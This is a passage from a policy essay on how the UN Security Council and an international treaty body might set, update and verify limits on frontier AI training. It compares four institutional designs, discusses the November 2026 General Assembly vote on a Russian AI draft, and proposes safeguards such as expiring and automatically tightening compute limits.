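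It also lets the head of its technical body lower a training limit at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. So the United States or China could still reject a stricter limit, but only after it had been in force for a month.

In the Security Council, one veto could block a stricter limit and leave the old one in force indefinitely. The Council could let a committee set the limits, as it let one list the Taliban assets to freeze. But if that committee worked by consensus, like the 1540 Committee, any of its fifteen members could block a change, rather than only the five permanent members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, has had this problem. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the group's control lists, and other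 members introduced new controls outside the group.

#### Inspection and willingness

Neither the Counter-Terrorism Committee nor the 1540 Committee can enter a country without its consent, which would be a serious fault in a system for controlling AI. Satellites and power records can reveal a very large data centre, but outsiders can't reliably tell whether its chips are running an old model or training a new one. A ban without inspectors can miss large violations. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme that came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989.

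The Council can order inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, it sent a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, whether or not Iraq agreed. Even though Iraq had just lost a war, it obstructed the inspectors until the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. That kind of pressure would not work on the United States or China.

Without inspectors, the Council would depend on national officials to carry out the rules. A parliament can quickly copy a limit on AI training into law, but finding unregistered chips takes trained staff and years of effort, and a government that thinks the rule was imposed on it has little reason to pay for that work. Under Resolution 1540, states likewise made more progress on passing prohibitions than on putting guards and customs controls in place.

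### The General Assembly vote of November 2026

A recent vote suggests that states would find it hard to agree on the UN's role. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) gives 42.

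The committee was voting on a draft that, according to EconoTimes, endorses the UN as a place where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development. The draft also supports a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the Assembly had already set up. The vote was not on whether the UN should regulate AI, and the draft would not be binding. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

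Not all of the 57 opponents rejected a UN role, either. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Zambia, which abstained, worried that poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next round of the dialogue.

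So the vote is weak evidence of how many governments would accept binding rules, but better evidence of where the permanent members stand. Russia introduced the text and China voted for it, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), while the United States objected and Britain criticised the lack of consensus. These governments would have to agree much more before a Chapter VII order on AI could pass.

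The 79 states' support for the Russian text is not evidence that they want the Security Council to make AI rules. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in setting those rules, and Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports a similar call for inclusive governance from the Assembly's president. Most developing countries would have no vote on a Council resolution. India, which also supported the Russian text, was one of the sharpest critics of Council legislation in 2004.

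### Four ways to make the rules

The Council could make AI rules alone, or governments could agree on them in a treaty without it. They could also combine the two by having the Council extend a treaty to countries that have not joined it, or by having a treaty body report violations to the Council.

| Design | Who consents | Who is covered | How limits change | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
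| Council alone | At least nine Council members, with no veto | All UN members | A new resolution, open to veto | A committee that relies on reports and invitations, unless the Council creates inspectors |
| Treaty alone | Each party | Parties, with export bans and other pressure on outsiders | As the treaty provides | The treaty's inspectors, in the parties' territory |
| Treaty that the Council extends | Each party, and the Council on behalf of the rest | All UN members | The treaty body for parties, with special terms for outsiders | The treaty's inspectors, if the Council orders outsiders to admit them |
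| Treaty body that reports to the Council | Each party | Parties, and any country the Council later acts against | The treaty body | The treaty's inspectors, with the Council deciding on penalties |

To see how these differ, suppose a rich country with no frontier developer stays out of an AI treaty. It already owns 50,000 advanced chips, and foreign intelligence services suspect it is training a forbidden model.

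If the Council alone had made the rule, the country would be in breach from the day training began, but the committee could only ask it for a report. If the government replied that the chips were being used for weather forecasting, nobody could enter the site to check.

Under a treaty alone, the country would have no duty to stop or to admit the parties' inspectors. The parties could refuse to sell it more chips or replacement parts, and impose sanctions of their own.

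A treaty also doesn't guarantee its parties much say over later rules. Under the 2025 draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council's members agree, and the other parties can only make recommendations. A country that joined would therefore let the United States and China rewrite its obligations. This arrangement is arguably less representative than the Security Council, where ten elected members also vote. The country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

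Some fairer models still recognise the leading powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all the members elect the other 22. An AI treaty could give the United States and China permanent seats on a similar board. It could limit their vetoes to a few decisions, such as amendments, and let a majority order inspections.

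#### Extending a treaty to outsiders

If the Council extended the treaty, the country in the example would have to obey the limits and, if the resolution said so, admit the inspectors. It would at least have had a chance to join the negotiations first. The Council has done similar things on a smaller scale. Resolution 1373 imposed on all states some duties taken from the terrorist financing convention. After North Korea left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, Resolution 1718 ordered it to act in line with the NPT's obligations. North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions, so extending a treaty does not guarantee that states will obey it.

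Imposing a whole AI treaty on every non-party would go further than either resolution did, and further than Talmon thinks the Charter allows. The Council should therefore extend only a few of the treaty's duties to non-parties, such as declaring large clusters, admitting inspectors and respecting the training limits.

Updating the limits would still be a problem. If the resolution fixed the limit that applied on the day of the vote, every later change would need another Council vote. If it adopted whatever limit the treaty body set in future, states outside the treaty would have to follow decisions made by a body in which they had no seat. As a compromise, those states could vote on changes to the limits in the technical body without joining the treaty. They could also have a few months to prepare before a stricter limit applied to them.

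The Council would do best to wait until a large majority of states, perhaps two-thirds, had joined an AI treaty before extending it to the rest. The extension would then affect only a minority that had refused terms most governments accepted, making it much easier to defend than Resolution 1373. But by waiting, the Council would lose most of its advantage in speed.

#### Reporting to the Council

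A **treaty body that reports to the Council** is the most familiar arrangement. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The atomic energy agency's inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the Council. After sanctions and negotiations, Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring in 2015 in return for relief from the sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Still, for some years the process produced limits that inspectors could check.

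The same process can fail, as it did with Syria. The OPCW found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention, and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia protected Syria with its veto, so the Council did little. An AI treaty body could expect similar trouble whenever it reported a permanent member or a close ally of one.

In the example, the country isn't a party, so the treaty's inspectors could not enter at first. But the treaty body could give the Council the evidence its members had collected. The Council could then find that this particular project threatened the peace, and order the country to stop and let the inspectors in. That would be an ordinary Chapter VII measure against one country, so nobody would have to settle whether the Council may legislate.

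A treaty backed by the Council seems the best starting point for limits on frontier development. The treaty would supply the technical staff and the consent of the countries that matter most, and the Council would deal with countries outside it one at a time. If many countries stayed out, the Council could later extend a few duties to all of them. It makes more sense for the Council to act without a treaty on narrow bans on private misuse, where governments mostly agree and the limits don't depend on a number that keeps changing.

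### Which safeguards answer which objections

If the Council does make rules for all states on AI, three safeguards would help, though each answers only part of the criticism.

An expiry date deals with the reverse veto, because no single government could keep an obsolete rule in force, but it is a clumsy way to update a training limit. If the members failed to agree on a new number, there would be no limit, and an old limit is usually better than none. The resolution could instead state that the limit falls to a third of its previous level each year unless the Council decides otherwise. A permanent member could then veto a proposal to loosen the limit, but it could not use its veto to stop the scheduled reductions.

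That schedule would also need an end date. After five years, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have fallen to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which sixteen H100 chips could reach in roughly three days. By then the rule would restrict small laboratories as well as frontier developers, so governments should have to vote to renew it.

An open debate answers the complaint that the Council doesn't listen to the countries it binds. It would also bring out practical problems, such as what a university with a large cluster has to declare or who pays for a small country's chip register. It helps less with the objection about consent, because countries outside the Council would still have no vote.

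Equal duties for the permanent members address the complaint of a double standard only if someone checks that those members comply. Resolution 1540 also formally binds all five. An AI resolution could improve on this by making other countries' duties begin only once international inspectors are working in American and Chinese data centres. Those duties would end without a Council vote if either country expelled the inspectors, so neither could use its veto to keep the others bound.

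This condition would let the United States or China bring down the whole system by shutting the inspectors out, though either could do great damage to any agreement by refusing to cooperate. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both sides said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but Wasil and colleagues note that compliance became harder to confirm.

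These safeguards don't solve the problem of an unwilling government that passes the required law and then does nothing. Inspectors could expose such a government, and it might agree to admit inspectors in return for access to chips it could not otherwise buy.
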